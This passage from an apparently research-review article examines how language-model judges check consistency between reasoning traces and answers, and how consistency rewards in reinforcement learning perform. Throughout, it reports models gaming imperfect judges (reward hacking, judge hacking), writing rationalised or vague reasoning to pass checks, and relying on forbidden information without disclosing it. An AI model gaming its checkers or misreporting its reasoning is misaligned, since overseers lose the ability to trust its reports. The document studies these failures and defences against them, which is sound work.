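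*LogicGraph* (2026), which uses formal logic puzzles, provides better evidence that judges fill in missing reasoning. In one case, a model concluded that something was "controlled" because it was operational and had dispensers, without citing the rule that connects these facts. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. The finding in *Critical or Compliant?* that omissions are detected less often than contradictions also held across several models, which detected 30 to 68 per cent of omissions and 70 to 94 per cent of contradictions.

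The "dilemma" in Mancoridis and Hitzig's title concerns how often a model's judgement of its own output agrees with what it set out to write, which is a different kind of consistency. Across 12 tests, models with higher agreement also repeated more medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. This link appears between models but not within a single model. It is also no longer statistically significant when the calculation leaves out the incomplete-explanation test and allows for the small number of models. The result is weak evidence that a self-consistent model is less safe, and it is not direct evidence about whether answers follow from traces.

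### Do models miss their own faults more often?

Mancoridis and Hitzig's study cannot show whether models judge their own explanations more leniently, because no model in it judged another model's explanations. Other studies suggest that models often do, but the size of the effect depends on the task and on how the text is presented to the judge.

In *RiddleBench* (2025), QwQ 32B flagged its own flawed reasoning 17.3 per cent of the time and another model's 44.1 per cent of the time. Its own errors may have been harder for any model to spot. On the difficult mathematics in *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was also worst on Gemini's solutions.

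*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after the study adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. This result concerns wrong answers and may not hold for faulty explanations.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate the same code patches either in a new conversation or just after writing them. Models rated a working patch above a faulty one 99 per cent of the time in a new conversation, but only 89 per cent of the time when they wrote and rated the patch in the same response. Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference. Tu and colleagues found no such leniency on factual questions. Qwen3-8B passed 61.4 per cent of its answers when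 it judged them immediately and 61.7 per cent when it judged them separately with the trace.

A consistency checker should therefore receive the transcript in a new conversation, and preferably be a different model from the one that wrote it. A new conversation is easy to set up and removes one source of leniency, but the checker may still share the original model's factual errors.

### Defences

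*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested judges that decided whether agents had completed tasks on websites. The judges could see the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. Rewriting the agents' reasoning without changing their actions raised the judges' false passes by up to 90 per cent.

Warning judges in the prompt not to trust the agent's reasoning helped some judges more than others. The most damaging kind of rewriting raised GPT-4o's false-pass rate by 27 percentage points without the warning and by 18 with it. The increase shrank from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. Giving judges a list of requirements for the task had less consistent effects.

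Giving the checkers more computation only partly offset the effect of the same rewriting. Taking a majority vote over 32 judgements instead of 4 lowered the relative rise in GPT-4o's false passes from nearly 93 to about 84 per cent. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 8,000 tokens (word fragments) before its verdict, instead of 1,000, reduced the rise from about 36 to 22 per cent.

The defences of strong warnings and removing the reasoning also lowered the share of successful work that judges recognised, by 10 to 20 percentage points. The judges had mostly become stricter and were not much better at distinguishing success from failure.

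*Gaming the Judge* recommends checking the reasoning's claims against observable evidence, but did not test this as a separate defence. The closest test was the warning, which directed judges to the user's goal, the actions and the screenshots. Evidence in an easier form may help a little, since GPT-4o's false-pass rate rose by 17.5 points when written captions replaced the screenshots, compared with 27.3 points with the screenshots. The rate still rose in both cases, so having the evidence available was not enough to make the judge use it.

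These defences don't transfer neatly to consistency checking. If an agent's reasoning falsely says that a task is finished and its answer repeats the claim, the two are consistent, and a checker is right to pass them. A consistency checker also can't ignore the reasoning, because it has to compare the reasoning with the answer.

The observable evidence for a consistency checker is the trace itself, so an auditor could require the checker to quote the sentence that states the trace's conclusion, then use a program to confirm that the sentence is there. This would catch invented quotations, but not a real sentence retracted later in the trace. Checks against the agent's actions would still be useful for finding reasoning that misdescribes what the agent did. Both checks matter more when the judge's verdict is also a training reward, because a model may then learn to write misleading text without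 anyone rewriting it.

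## Rewarding a model for answers that match its reasoning

Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer. The model writes several responses to each question, a program compares each answer with an answer key, and training makes the responses with right answers more likely, including their reasoning. If the model argues for option C but then correctly answers B, training reinforces the argument for C along with the answer. Some developers add a consistency reward to prevent this.

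### How answer-only training weakens consistency

In the law-exam experiment by Lin and colleagues, the model's accuracy rose from 29.3 to 58.5 per cent, but its share of inconsistent responses also rose, from 7 to 31 per cent. The questions came from a Chinese judicial examination and could have several correct options. Lin and colleagues sort the mismatches into three types, shown here with invented answers.

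| Type | Options the reasoning supports | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Over-exclusion | None | B |
| Over-selection | B and C | B |
| Dissociated answer | B | C |

Over-selection and dissociated answers accounted for most of the increase. The researchers interpret the over-selection as a growing reluctance to rule out wrong options. Some of these cases may be mild, since the reasoning may call the extra option only plausible, whereas dissociated answers plainly reverse the conclusion of the reasoning.

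The same thing can happen with questions about images. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on right answers alone and tested it on five benchmarks. Its inconsistency rate rose from 6 per cent at step 60 to 19 per cent at step 140, while its accuracy rose from 51 to 54 per cent over the whole run. Inconsistency also rose on questions without options, from 1.8 to 14.7 per cent, so the problem was not limited to choosing the wrong letter.

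Answer-only training doesn't always have this effect. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, which have no images, its inconsistency rate on the five benchmarks fell from 5.0 to 3.4 per cent.

Studies also differ on whether the reasoning or the answer is more often wrong when the two conflict. Huang and colleagues examined Video-R1-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions about videos. On MMVU, 18.4 per cent of its responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, and 2.5 per cent had flawed reasoning and a right answer. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, found the opposite in four models trained on questions about images. When the reasoning and the answer conflicted, the answer was right more often than the reasoning's conclusion.

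### CLARity's reward

Lin and colleagues' method, CLARity, combines a consistency penalty with a reward for correct answers. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads the question and the reasoning trace, but not the answer, and lists the options the reasoning supports. The model being trained loses a point if this list is unclear or differs from its answer, and gains a point if its answer contains exactly the correct options.

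The table adds up these points for a question whose right answer is B. It leaves out a small penalty for bad formatting.

| Reasoning supports | Final answer | Points for the answer | Points for consistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | C | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A right answer that contradicts its reasoning therefore earns no more than a wrong answer that follows from it.

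The small model needs little knowledge of law, but it needs traces that include an explicit conclusion about each option. Training therefore begins with a short stage on 500 questions, which rewards the model being trained for discussing the options one at a time, whether or not its answer is right. This also makes it harder for the model to avoid the later penalty by writing vaguely. The main stage drops this reward so that the model can reason more freely.

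CLARity also changes the training questions. It turns the options of easy questions into separate statements, then combines statements from different questions into new, harder questions.

### What CLARity improved

Lin and colleagues tested CLARity on law and medicine. The table shows average percentages across the two subjects. "Both" is the share of responses that were both correct and consistent.

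| Training | Consistent | Right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 39.4 | 35.5 |
| Answer reward only | 75.3 | 61.1 | 51.4 |
| Answer reward, new questions | 82.2 | 61.1 | 55.1 |
| Two stages with consistency reward | 91.6 | 59.3 | 56.0 |
| Full CLARity | 91.8 | 61.3 | 58.9 |

CLARity's full method achieved 91.8 per cent consistency, compared with 75.3 per cent for answer-only training. Two-stage training with the consistency reward achieved almost all of this gain without the new questions, but lowered accuracy by nearly two points. The untrained model was already 90.5 per cent consistent, so CLARity mostly prevented the drop in consistency seen with answer-only training.

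The law results show where the extra consistency came from:

| Law questions | Right, consistent | Right, inconsistent | Wrong, consistent | Wrong, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 951 | 285 | 513 | 365 |
| Full CLARity | 1,150 | 42 | 840 | 82 |

In law, CLARity produced 199 more responses that were both right and consistent, but also 327 more that were wrong and consistent. The total number of right answers fell slightly, from 1,236 to 1,192. The paper's subtitle, *Reasoning Consistency Alone Can Teach Reinforced Experts*, therefore overstates this result. A consistent wrong response can still be more useful than an inconsistent one, because a reader can find the mistake in the reasoning.

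Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the reward and a different model, DeepSeek-V3, judged consistency afterwards, so the improvement can't come only from quirks of the reward model. Using a separate judge is especially useful here because the 7-billion-parameter model being trained started as a copy of the reward model.

The researchers checked both judges, though not thoroughly. The reward model caught 94 per cent of the mismatches that DeepSeek-V3 found, but the researchers give no false-alarm rate. One graduate compared traces and answers for 100 responses in each subject, and these ratings had an average correlation of 0.61 with DeepSeek-V3's. If a graduate and DeepSeek-V3 each gave yes-or-no verdicts and flagged 30 per cent of the responses, a correlation of 0.61 would mean they disagreed on about 16 per cent of them.

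Those responses all came from the model trained only on answers. CLARity's traces may be easier to judge, because its first stage trained the model to evaluate each option explicitly. If DeepSeek-V3 raised fewer false alarms on them, the measured improvement would exceed the real one. In law, though, the gap between the two models is 25 points, and false alarms seem unlikely to explain all of it.

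Lin and colleagues also asked people who had passed the professional exams in law or medicine to rate 50 randomly chosen responses on five-point scales. The table lists the average scores for answer-only training first, then for CLARity.

| Quality | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Logical validity of the reasoning and conclusion | 3.0 → 3.1 | 3.5 → 3.8 |
| Accuracy and use of professional knowledge | 2.6 → 2.8 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
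| Readability | 2.9 → 2.9 | 3.3 → 3.5 |

The paper calls these gains substantial, but they are at most 0.3 points and are reported without margins of error. The gain in logical validity was smallest in law, where measured consistency rose most. The experts may have noticed fewer of the mismatches than DeepSeek-V3 detected, or given them less weight than other faults in the reasoning.

### ACRE's shuffled options

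ACRE, the method of Huang and colleagues, computes its reward without a judge. After the model reasons and answers, the software shuffles the options and asks the same model to answer again, given the same reasoning. In the train example, if 16:15 moves from option B to option D, a model that follows reasoning ending in "16:15" should change its answer from B to D.

Besides the judged consistency rate, Huang and colleagues report a second measure, which needs no judge:

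shuffling consistency rate = cases with the same answer after shuffling ÷ all test cases

The table gives their results on MMVU, in per cent.

| Training | Judged consistent | Same answer after shuffling | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 82.3 | 31.4 | 61.3 |
| Answer reward only | 79.7 | 49.8 | 60.8 |
| ACRE | 82.8 | 74.6 | 65.6 |

Answer-only training made the model slightly less consistent according to the judge, but much more consistent under shuffling. One reason is that traces that end with a letter score worse under shuffling. If a trace concludes "so the answer is B" and the model answers B again after the options have moved, the answer matches the trace's last line but counts as a change. Huang and colleagues find that the model often wrote such endings before reinforcement learning. On another video benchmark, VideoMME, it kept the same answer only 12.5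 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected from random choice among four options.

ACRE's large gain under shuffling is also partly due to its reward using the same procedure as the test. The judged consistency rate, which is more independent evidence, rose by 3.1 points on MMVU compared with answer-only training, and by 6.2 points on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 points on three video benchmarks and 1.5 points on two mathematics benchmarks. Training took 24 per cent more computing time.

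The reward depends on whether each of the two answers is right. The last column of the table assumes that a right first answer earns the usual 1 point, and leaves out the rewards for format and length.

| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Consistency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
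| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

With these weights, ACRE rewards being right much more than being consistent. A model whose first answer is right loses only 0.1 points if it changes its answer after shuffling. A model that gives the same wrong answer twice gets a lower reward than one that is right only the second time.

The researchers chose the weights by comparing accuracy on MMVU, which is also one of the test benchmarks. In one comparison, a pair of answers received the full 1 point if at least one was right. Accuracy was 64.5 per cent, compared with 60.8 per cent from answer-only training and 65.6 per cent for ACRE's best result. Most of the accuracy gain on this benchmark therefore did not depend on rewarding two right answers more than one. A second attempt at each question may help simply by showing which traces make the right answer easier to find.

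### How well developers test the judges they use as rewards

Cao and colleagues tested their reward model more fully than the other developers discussed here. They trained a small NLI classifier that reads the question along with the trace and the answer. GPT-5 labelled about 90,000 examples, and the researchers kept a fifth of them for testing. The classifier agreed with GPT-5 on 87 per cent of the test examples, but was much weaker on mathematics than on puzzles:

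| Questions | Recall (%) | False-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 97.5 | 2.9 |
| Spatial relations | 87.4 | 8.9 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 | 13.9 |

Training with this reward reduced inconsistency most where the classifier was most accurate. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate fell from 16.3 to 3.4 per cent on one set of puzzles and from 12.5 to 2.5 per cent on another. On the two mathematics benchmarks it fell from 15.8 to 8.3 and from 9.9 to 6.5 per cent. The reward was less reliable with smaller models, and a 2-billion-parameter model became less consistent on one of the mathematics benchmarks. GPT-5 also measured these results, so the measurement would not reveal any mistakes the classifier had learned from GPT-5.

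Cao and colleagues also replaced the classifier with GPT-4o-mini for training on spatial questions. Inconsistency was lower than with the classifier, at 6.0 per cent compared with 7.4, but so was accuracy, at 75.3 per cent compared with 78.2. More of the responses were consistent but wrong. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o-mini relied on its own knowledge when it scored responses, but they did not test this. A lower inconsistency rate is not enough to show that one judge gives a better reward than another.

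The weight given to the consistency reward also affects accuracy. When Cao and colleagues added the classifier's score directly to the answer reward, inconsistency fell to about 1 per cent or less on three of the five benchmarks, but accuracy was lower than with their full method on all five. Their training algorithm compares responses to the same question. Late in training, most of these responses earn the same answer reward, so the consistency score can determine which ones the algorithm reinforces. The full method prevents this by scaling the two rewards separately before combining them.

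Other developers report less about their judges. Jia and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b rank the correct responses to each question by the quality of their reasoning, and gave the better ones more reward. This reduced the share of responses that were correct but inconsistent from 6.2 to 1.2 per cent. In their test of the judge, ranking gave steadier rewards than scoring each response separately, but steady rewards can still be wrong. They also manually inspected the judge that measured inconsistency and found that it sometimes wrongly flagged responses as inconsistent when the options' text appeared only in the image, but they give no error rate.

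In *Think with Extra-Image*, Wu, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify farmland in satellite images. Their judge, Qwen3-32B, gives one point only if the reasoning addresses the question, agrees with the answer and is coherent. They publish the full prompt but don't report the judge's error rate. Because one score covers all three requirements, it is impossible to tell which one a response failed.

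Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, trained a model to detect false assumptions in questions about images, and rewarded it partly for reasoning that supported its answer. They don't name the judge that checked for this support when they describe the reward, and they report no test of its verdicts. The trained model detected false assumptions better than the original, but that doesn't show that the judge was accurate, because the model was also rewarded for right answers.

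These papers are too few to show how common untested judges are in the field, but examples are easy to find. The practice goes back to the first half of 2025, when *TACO* (2025) used an external model to score both the consistency and the correctness of responses to questions about images.

Models that act as judges can have the same problem. *OS-Oracle* (2025) describes training a model to judge actions on a computer screen. The model sometimes gave reasons that supported an action and then classified the action as wrong. The developers added a reward for verdicts that matched the reasons, and used both fixed rules and another model to determine which verdict the reasons supported.

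### Which half of the response changes

A model can remove a mismatch by changing its answer to follow the reasoning or by changing the reasoning to suit the answer. The consistency reward is the same either way, so the answer reward determines which change gives the higher total reward.

Suppose the right answer is B. Under CLARity's rules, a model that reasons its way to B but answers C scores −1. It would score 1 if it changed its answer to B, but only 0 if it changed its reasoning to support C, so the reward teaches it to answer from its reasoning. A model that reasons its way to C but answers B scores 0. It would still score 0 if it changed its answer to C, but 1 if its reasoning supported B. The model may earn that 1 by learning to reason correctly, or by choosing B as before and writing a better-looking argument for it.

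The effect of the reward therefore depends on which kind of mismatch is common. For Video-R1-7B on MMVU, where the reasoning was usually right and the answer wrong, a reward like CLARity's should mostly improve the answers. For the models that Cao and colleagues studied, it should mostly change the reasoning. Their results on one set of puzzles fit this. Training with the consistency reward raised accuracy only from 76.1 to 76.6 per cent, but right answers that did not match their reasoning fell from 12.9 to 2.9 per cent of responses, and right answers that did match rose from 62.6 to 73.6 per cent.

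One of Cao and colleagues' own examples suggests that the new reasoning can be a rationalisation, though a single example can't show how often this happens. The task was to decide whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera, and the right answer was the cone. Before training with the consistency reward, the model noted that the cone was near the bottom edge of the image and looked smaller than the trailer. It concluded that the trailer was closer, then answered that the cone was. After training, it made the same observations about the cone, concluded that its size and position suggested it was closer, and gave the same answer. The paper presents this as a corrected reasoning step. The new argument is partly reasonable, because an object near the bottom of a picture often is closer, but looking smaller is not a sign of being close.

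ACRE puts less direct pressure on the text of the reasoning. Suppose a trace contains an addition error and gives the train's arrival time as 16:25, but the model ignores the trace and answers 16:15 before and after shuffling. Both answers are right, so the response earns the full reward despite the mismatch. ACRE avoids a judge's errors, but it can't distinguish a model that follows its reasoning from one that solves the question again each time.

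Neither CLARity's evaluation nor ACRE's alters a step in the trained model's reasoning to see whether the answer changes. Huang and colleagues show that, on one video question, the ACRE model paid more attention to its reasoning and the options when choosing an answer than the model trained only on answers did. A single example is weak evidence, and attention to the reasoning doesn't establish that the answer depended on it.

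Another approach is to keep the same reward but change how the model learns from it. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) define three requirements for faithful reasoning. The trace must contain enough information to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that influences the answer, and changing the trace must change the answer. A consistency reward at best encourages the first requirement.

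One of their methods stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during the calculation of each training update, so the model has to learn to get the answer from its reasoning. They tested this and three related methods on arithmetic questions with hints, on code repair where a model could cheat by memorising the visible tests, and on ordinary mathematics. The methods made reliance on hints and cheating more visible in the traces, but the third requirement remains difficult to measure. When they compared two models by how much removing the trace changed the answer, the model that more often disclosed using hints appeared to depend less on its reasoning.

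## Whether trained models learn to pass without being consistent

When a consistency score rises during training, the checker is passing more responses, but the score can't show why. The model may have become more consistent, or it may be reward hacking, which means earning more reward without getting better at what the developers wanted.

### Four ways a consistency score can rise

Suppose a model often contradicts its own reasoning on the train question, where the right answer is 16:15 (option B). Any of these changes would raise its consistency score:

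| What changes | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The answer now follows from the reasoning | The trace works out 16:15, but the model answers C | The trace works out 16:15, and the model takes its answer, B, from the trace |
| The reasoning now fits an answer reached in another way | The trace works out 16:25, but the model recognises B as right and answers B | The model still recognises B, and the trace now works out 16:15 |
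| The reasoning becomes too vague to contradict anything | The trace works out 16:25, but the model answers B | The trace says "Allowing for the length of the journey, B fits best", and the model answers B |
| The checker makes more false passes | The trace works out 16:25, the model answers B, and the checker flags the case | The trace and answer still disagree, but the wording has drifted to text that the checker passes |

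The extra false passes are the only cases where the reasoning clearly doesn't match the answer. Reasoning fitted to the answer is consistent with it but unfaithful. Vague reasoning is harder to classify. A checker that only compares conclusions should pass it, but Santano's scanner might flag it as perfunctory.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a general problem with imperfect scorers, which can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark. Training then does not favor the proof, and the fabricated argument may be easier to produce.

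Further tests on the trained model can help tell the changes apart:

| Test | Answer follows | Reasoning fitted | Reasoning vague | More false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a step in the trace and let the model finish | The answer changes to match | The answer stays the same | There may be no step to change | Either result is possible |
| Remove a hint that the trace doesn't mention | The answer stays the same | The answer changes, if the hint produced it | The answer may change | Either result is possible |
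| Count the traces that give no real steps | Steady | Steady | Rises | Steady |
| Have people read a sample of passed responses | Few mismatches | Few mismatches | Few clear mismatches | More mismatches than before training |

Several of these changes can happen together. A developer should also run the tests on a model trained without the consistency reward, because answer-only training changes the reasoning too.

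Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, used a version of the hint test. They gave Llama-3.1-8B algebra questions, each with a set of solved problems that included the question itself, and told it not to use the solutions. When they replaced the question's solution with one to an unrelated problem, accuracy fell by 18.1 percentage points. The share of traces that acknowledged using the solutions differed by only 1.6 points between the two conditions. The model evidently relied on the solution much more often than its reasoning disclosed.

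An off-the-shelf reward model scored correct responses lower if they acknowledged using the solution. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while the share that acknowledged the solutions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. The researchers also trained models on the preferences of two reward models, for these questions and for a task about gender stereotypes. In seven of eight comparisons, the models relied more on the forbidden information after training, while their acknowledgement of it either rose less or fell.

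These reward models did not score consistency. A trace that never mentions the solution can still lead to the answer, so a consistency checker would be right to pass it. Ferreira and colleagues reduced misleading explanations in both tasks by showing the reward model whether removing the forbidden information had changed the answer. A consistency checker could use this result too, but it would then be checking faithfulness as well.

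### What happened with weaker checkers in CLARity

Lin and colleagues discuss reward hacking in their work on CLARity, the method that penalises a model when its answer differs from the one a small judge infers from its reasoning. They compared the verdicts of Qwen2.5 judges of three sizes with those of DeepSeek-V3. Recall was 94 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter judge used in the full method, 40 per cent with 1.5 billion parameters and 21 per cent with 0.5 billion.

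A judge with low recall weakens a model's incentive to be consistent. Under CLARity's rules, a correct answer that contradicts the model's reasoning earns 0.06 points on average if the judge catches 94 per cent of mismatches, but 0.60 if it catches 40 per cent.

Training with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge produced poorer responses than the full method, according to a language model that compared their overall quality. The researchers suggest that the weak judge encouraged simple, superficial text that it could easily read, "potentially leading to reward hacking". The result fits that explanation, but a weak incentive might also have produced poorer responses even if the trained model did not exploit the judge's mistakes.

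The 7-billion-parameter judge caused a similar problem when Lin and colleagues left out CLARity's first stage, which rewards the model being trained for discussing the options one at a time. Responses became much shorter, more of them treated the question as a whole instead of examining each option, and their judged quality fell. The researchers conclude that the model learned to prefer superficial reasoning, and that it "may even attempt to conceal complex reasoning to avoid penalties".

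The shorter responses are good evidence that the reasoning became thinner. They are much weaker evidence of concealment, because the model may simply have reasoned less, and the experiment did not look for reasoning that was missing from the text. The number of responses that treat the question as a whole is also ambiguous evidence. It rose in the second stage of the full method too, before levelling off, and the researchers take that rise as a sign that the model was adapting its reasoning to the question. The lower quality scores support their distinction between the two cases, but those scores cover qualities such as clarity and professionalism, not whether the answer followed from the reasoning.

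In another experiment, fixed text patterns replaced the judge. Answer accuracy dropped by 11.4 per cent, and the responses became shorter and focused on matching the patterns. Checking for patterns with a program is completely repeatable and costs almost nothing, but it rewards particular wording, which the model learned to produce.

CLARity's improvement in consistency carried over to a new kind of question, which suggests that it taught more than a format. The new questions combined options from different original law questions. On these, the model trained only on answers was consistent 55.4 per cent of the time. A version trained in two stages with the consistency reward reached 90.2 per cent, although it had never trained on recombined questions. Some of the improvement could still be fitted reasoning, which would carry over just as well. The comparison also assumes that DeepSeek-V3 makes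 false passes equally often on both models' text.

### Acceptance rose while accuracy did not

More direct evidence that training can increase false passes comes from work on judges that assess correctness. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Both models first learned from 2,000 worked solutions. The smaller model then answered 33 per cent of 200 held-out problems correctly, and the larger answered 61 per cent.

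Each model then went through reinforcement learning with a fixed judge. The judge received the problem and the solution, but not the reference answer, and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The reward, between 0 and 1, depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no". At each step, the model wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems, and training reinforced the solutions that scored above average for their problem.

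The study paired eight judges, of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with policies (the models being trained) in 12 combinations. The table shows seven of these pairings and the two control runs, which used true labels instead of the judge's score. Accuracy is for the policy's most likely answer to each held-out problem, and all figures are percentages.

| Source of the reward | Policy | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
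|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 78 → 99 | 61 → 43 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 69 → 90 | 61 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 |
| True labels | 0.5B | – | 33 → 32 |
| True labels | 1.5B | – | 61 → 65 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Averaged over each pairing's runs, accuracy never rose by more than four points, and by step 150 it was flat or lower. By the end of training with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the judge accepted virtually all of the smaller policy's answers, though 9 per cent of them were right.

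On a larger set of 500 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points when trained with true labels (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the same training could improve this policy, but it did not do so with the judges' rewards. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points from true labels, with an interval that includes zero, so its failure to improve may have nothing to do with the judges. But its accuracy stayed at about a third with true labels and collapsed with the weakest judges, which suggests that the judges caused the collapse.

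A developer watching the training could have missed the problem, because the accuracy of the solutions written during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. For the smaller policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge, it rose at one point from 23 to 47 per cent. Wang examined four of these pairings and found that most of the rise came from the policy's sampled answers becoming less random. The samples more often matched the answer that was already the policy's most likely one, and that answer was right no more often than before.

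Wang and an AI agent read 20 wrong answers that the judge had accepted from each of 11 pairings. The answers were fluent, ordinary solutions. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the policy's answer even though it added these and got 31 instead of 41.

The experiment shows that training can exploit a judge's false passes, but not how readily it would exploit those of a consistency checker, because the judges had to rate correctness. In this example, 31 is wrong, but it is the conclusion that the trace reaches. A checker that compares conclusions should therefore pass it, although one that checks the steps should not. Of the 220 answers, 127 had a wrong plan as their first error, 54 an arithmetic slip and 28 a misread quantity. Only one was recorded as a plain mismatch, a solution that worked out 1,350 and then gave 135 as its answer.

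### The fooled fraction

Judges start with different false-pass rates, so Wang measures the change relative to how far the rate could rise. The fooled fraction is:

h = (F − F₀) ÷ (1 − F₀)

F is the current false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and F₀ is its starting value. For this measure, a judge accepts any answer that scores above a fixed threshold, set so that it initially accepts 80 per cent of right answers. The fraction is 0 if the false-pass rate hasn't changed and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer.

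For the smaller policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, F₀ was 0.161 and F averaged 0.47 between steps 101 and 150. The fooled fraction is (0.47 − 0.161) ÷ (1 − 0.161), or about 0.37. This means that during training the judge's false-pass rate rose 37 per cent of the way from its original value to 1, where the judge would accept everything.

The same measure would work for a consistency checker, with mismatches in place of wrong answers. Suppose 200 of a model's 1,000 responses are mismatches. The checker catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 800 sound responses, for a total of 160 + 40 = 200 flags. After training, the model still produces 200 mismatches, but the checker catches only 20 per cent of them, with the same false-alarm rate. It now flags 40 + 40 = 80 responses, so the reported consistency rate rises from 80 to 92 per cent although the model is no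 more consistent. The false-pass rate has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, so h is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

The usual correction for a checker's mistakes would make the estimate worse if the developer used the old error rates. The corrected mismatch rate would be (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 4 per cent, when the real rate is still 20 per cent. Reading a sample of passed responses would reveal the problem. Mismatches made up 40 of the 800 passed responses (5 per cent) before training and 160 of 920 (17 per cent) afterwards, so people who read 100 passed responses each time should notice the difference.

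### Why better judges held up better

The table shows the results for the smaller policy with each of its seven judges. The AUC is the chance that, before training, the judge scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Judge | AUC at the start | F₀ | F at steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.449 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
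| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.430 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.450 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.268 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.282 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.265 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.161 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Judges with a higher AUC generally had a lower fooled fraction. The rank correlation over the 12 pairings was −0.69, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The larger judge in each family did better, but size predicted performance poorly across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

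The training method may explain this, because it reinforces whichever of the eight solutions score above average. If a judge often scores wrong solutions above right ones, training reinforces errors from the first step, and the policy soon writes more of them. With a judge that usually scores right solutions higher, training reinforces fewer errors. It still reinforces some, because sometimes all eight solutions are wrong, and then even a good judge can only favor the most convincing one. Wang did not test this explanation.

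Two planned comparisons count against the explanation that the gap in ability between judge and policy matters more than the judge's quality. In each, the pairing with the larger gap in the judge's favour reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 sooner, by a factor of about 3.5 in one. But 12 pairings that share judges and policies are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. The judges were also small and gave verdicts without writing any reasoning, so the exact figures should not be applied to today's much stronger judges.

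The corresponding measure for a consistency checker is how well it separates mismatches from sound responses in the policy's own traces. This may be easier than judging correctness. When Lin and colleagues used their 7-billion-parameter judge to look for any error in legal reasoning, the trained model's consistency was 68.2 per cent, about the same as with no judge (69.3 per cent). When the judge only had to identify the conclusions, consistency was 93.8 per cent. In medicine, however, consistency was higher when the judge looked for errors (96.4 per cent) than when it identified conclusions (89.3 per cent), so the simpler task does not always work better.

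### Making the judge commit to an answer first

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found a similar pattern when a model trains on its own judgements. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems, judged its answers without a reference answer, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Its pass rate on the test problems rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. Accuracy was low because the answer format suppressed reasoning, so this experiment did not test consistency either. Training on true labels instead of the model's judgements raised accuracy slightly, but the judge still overstated accuracy by about as much.

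Adding judges from other model families was only a partial defence. Zhou asked a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to judge the wrong answers and counted one as accepted only if all three agreed. The panel accepted 44 per cent before training and 55 per cent after. In Wang's results, errors that a policy had learned with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge had almost no extra success with a Llama judge, but those learned with larger Qwen judges had some.

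A judge instructed to recompute the answer still passed 71.9 per cent of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before using the one it was assessing, it passed 1.2 per cent. Using the second method as a training reward kept the false-pass rate at zero.

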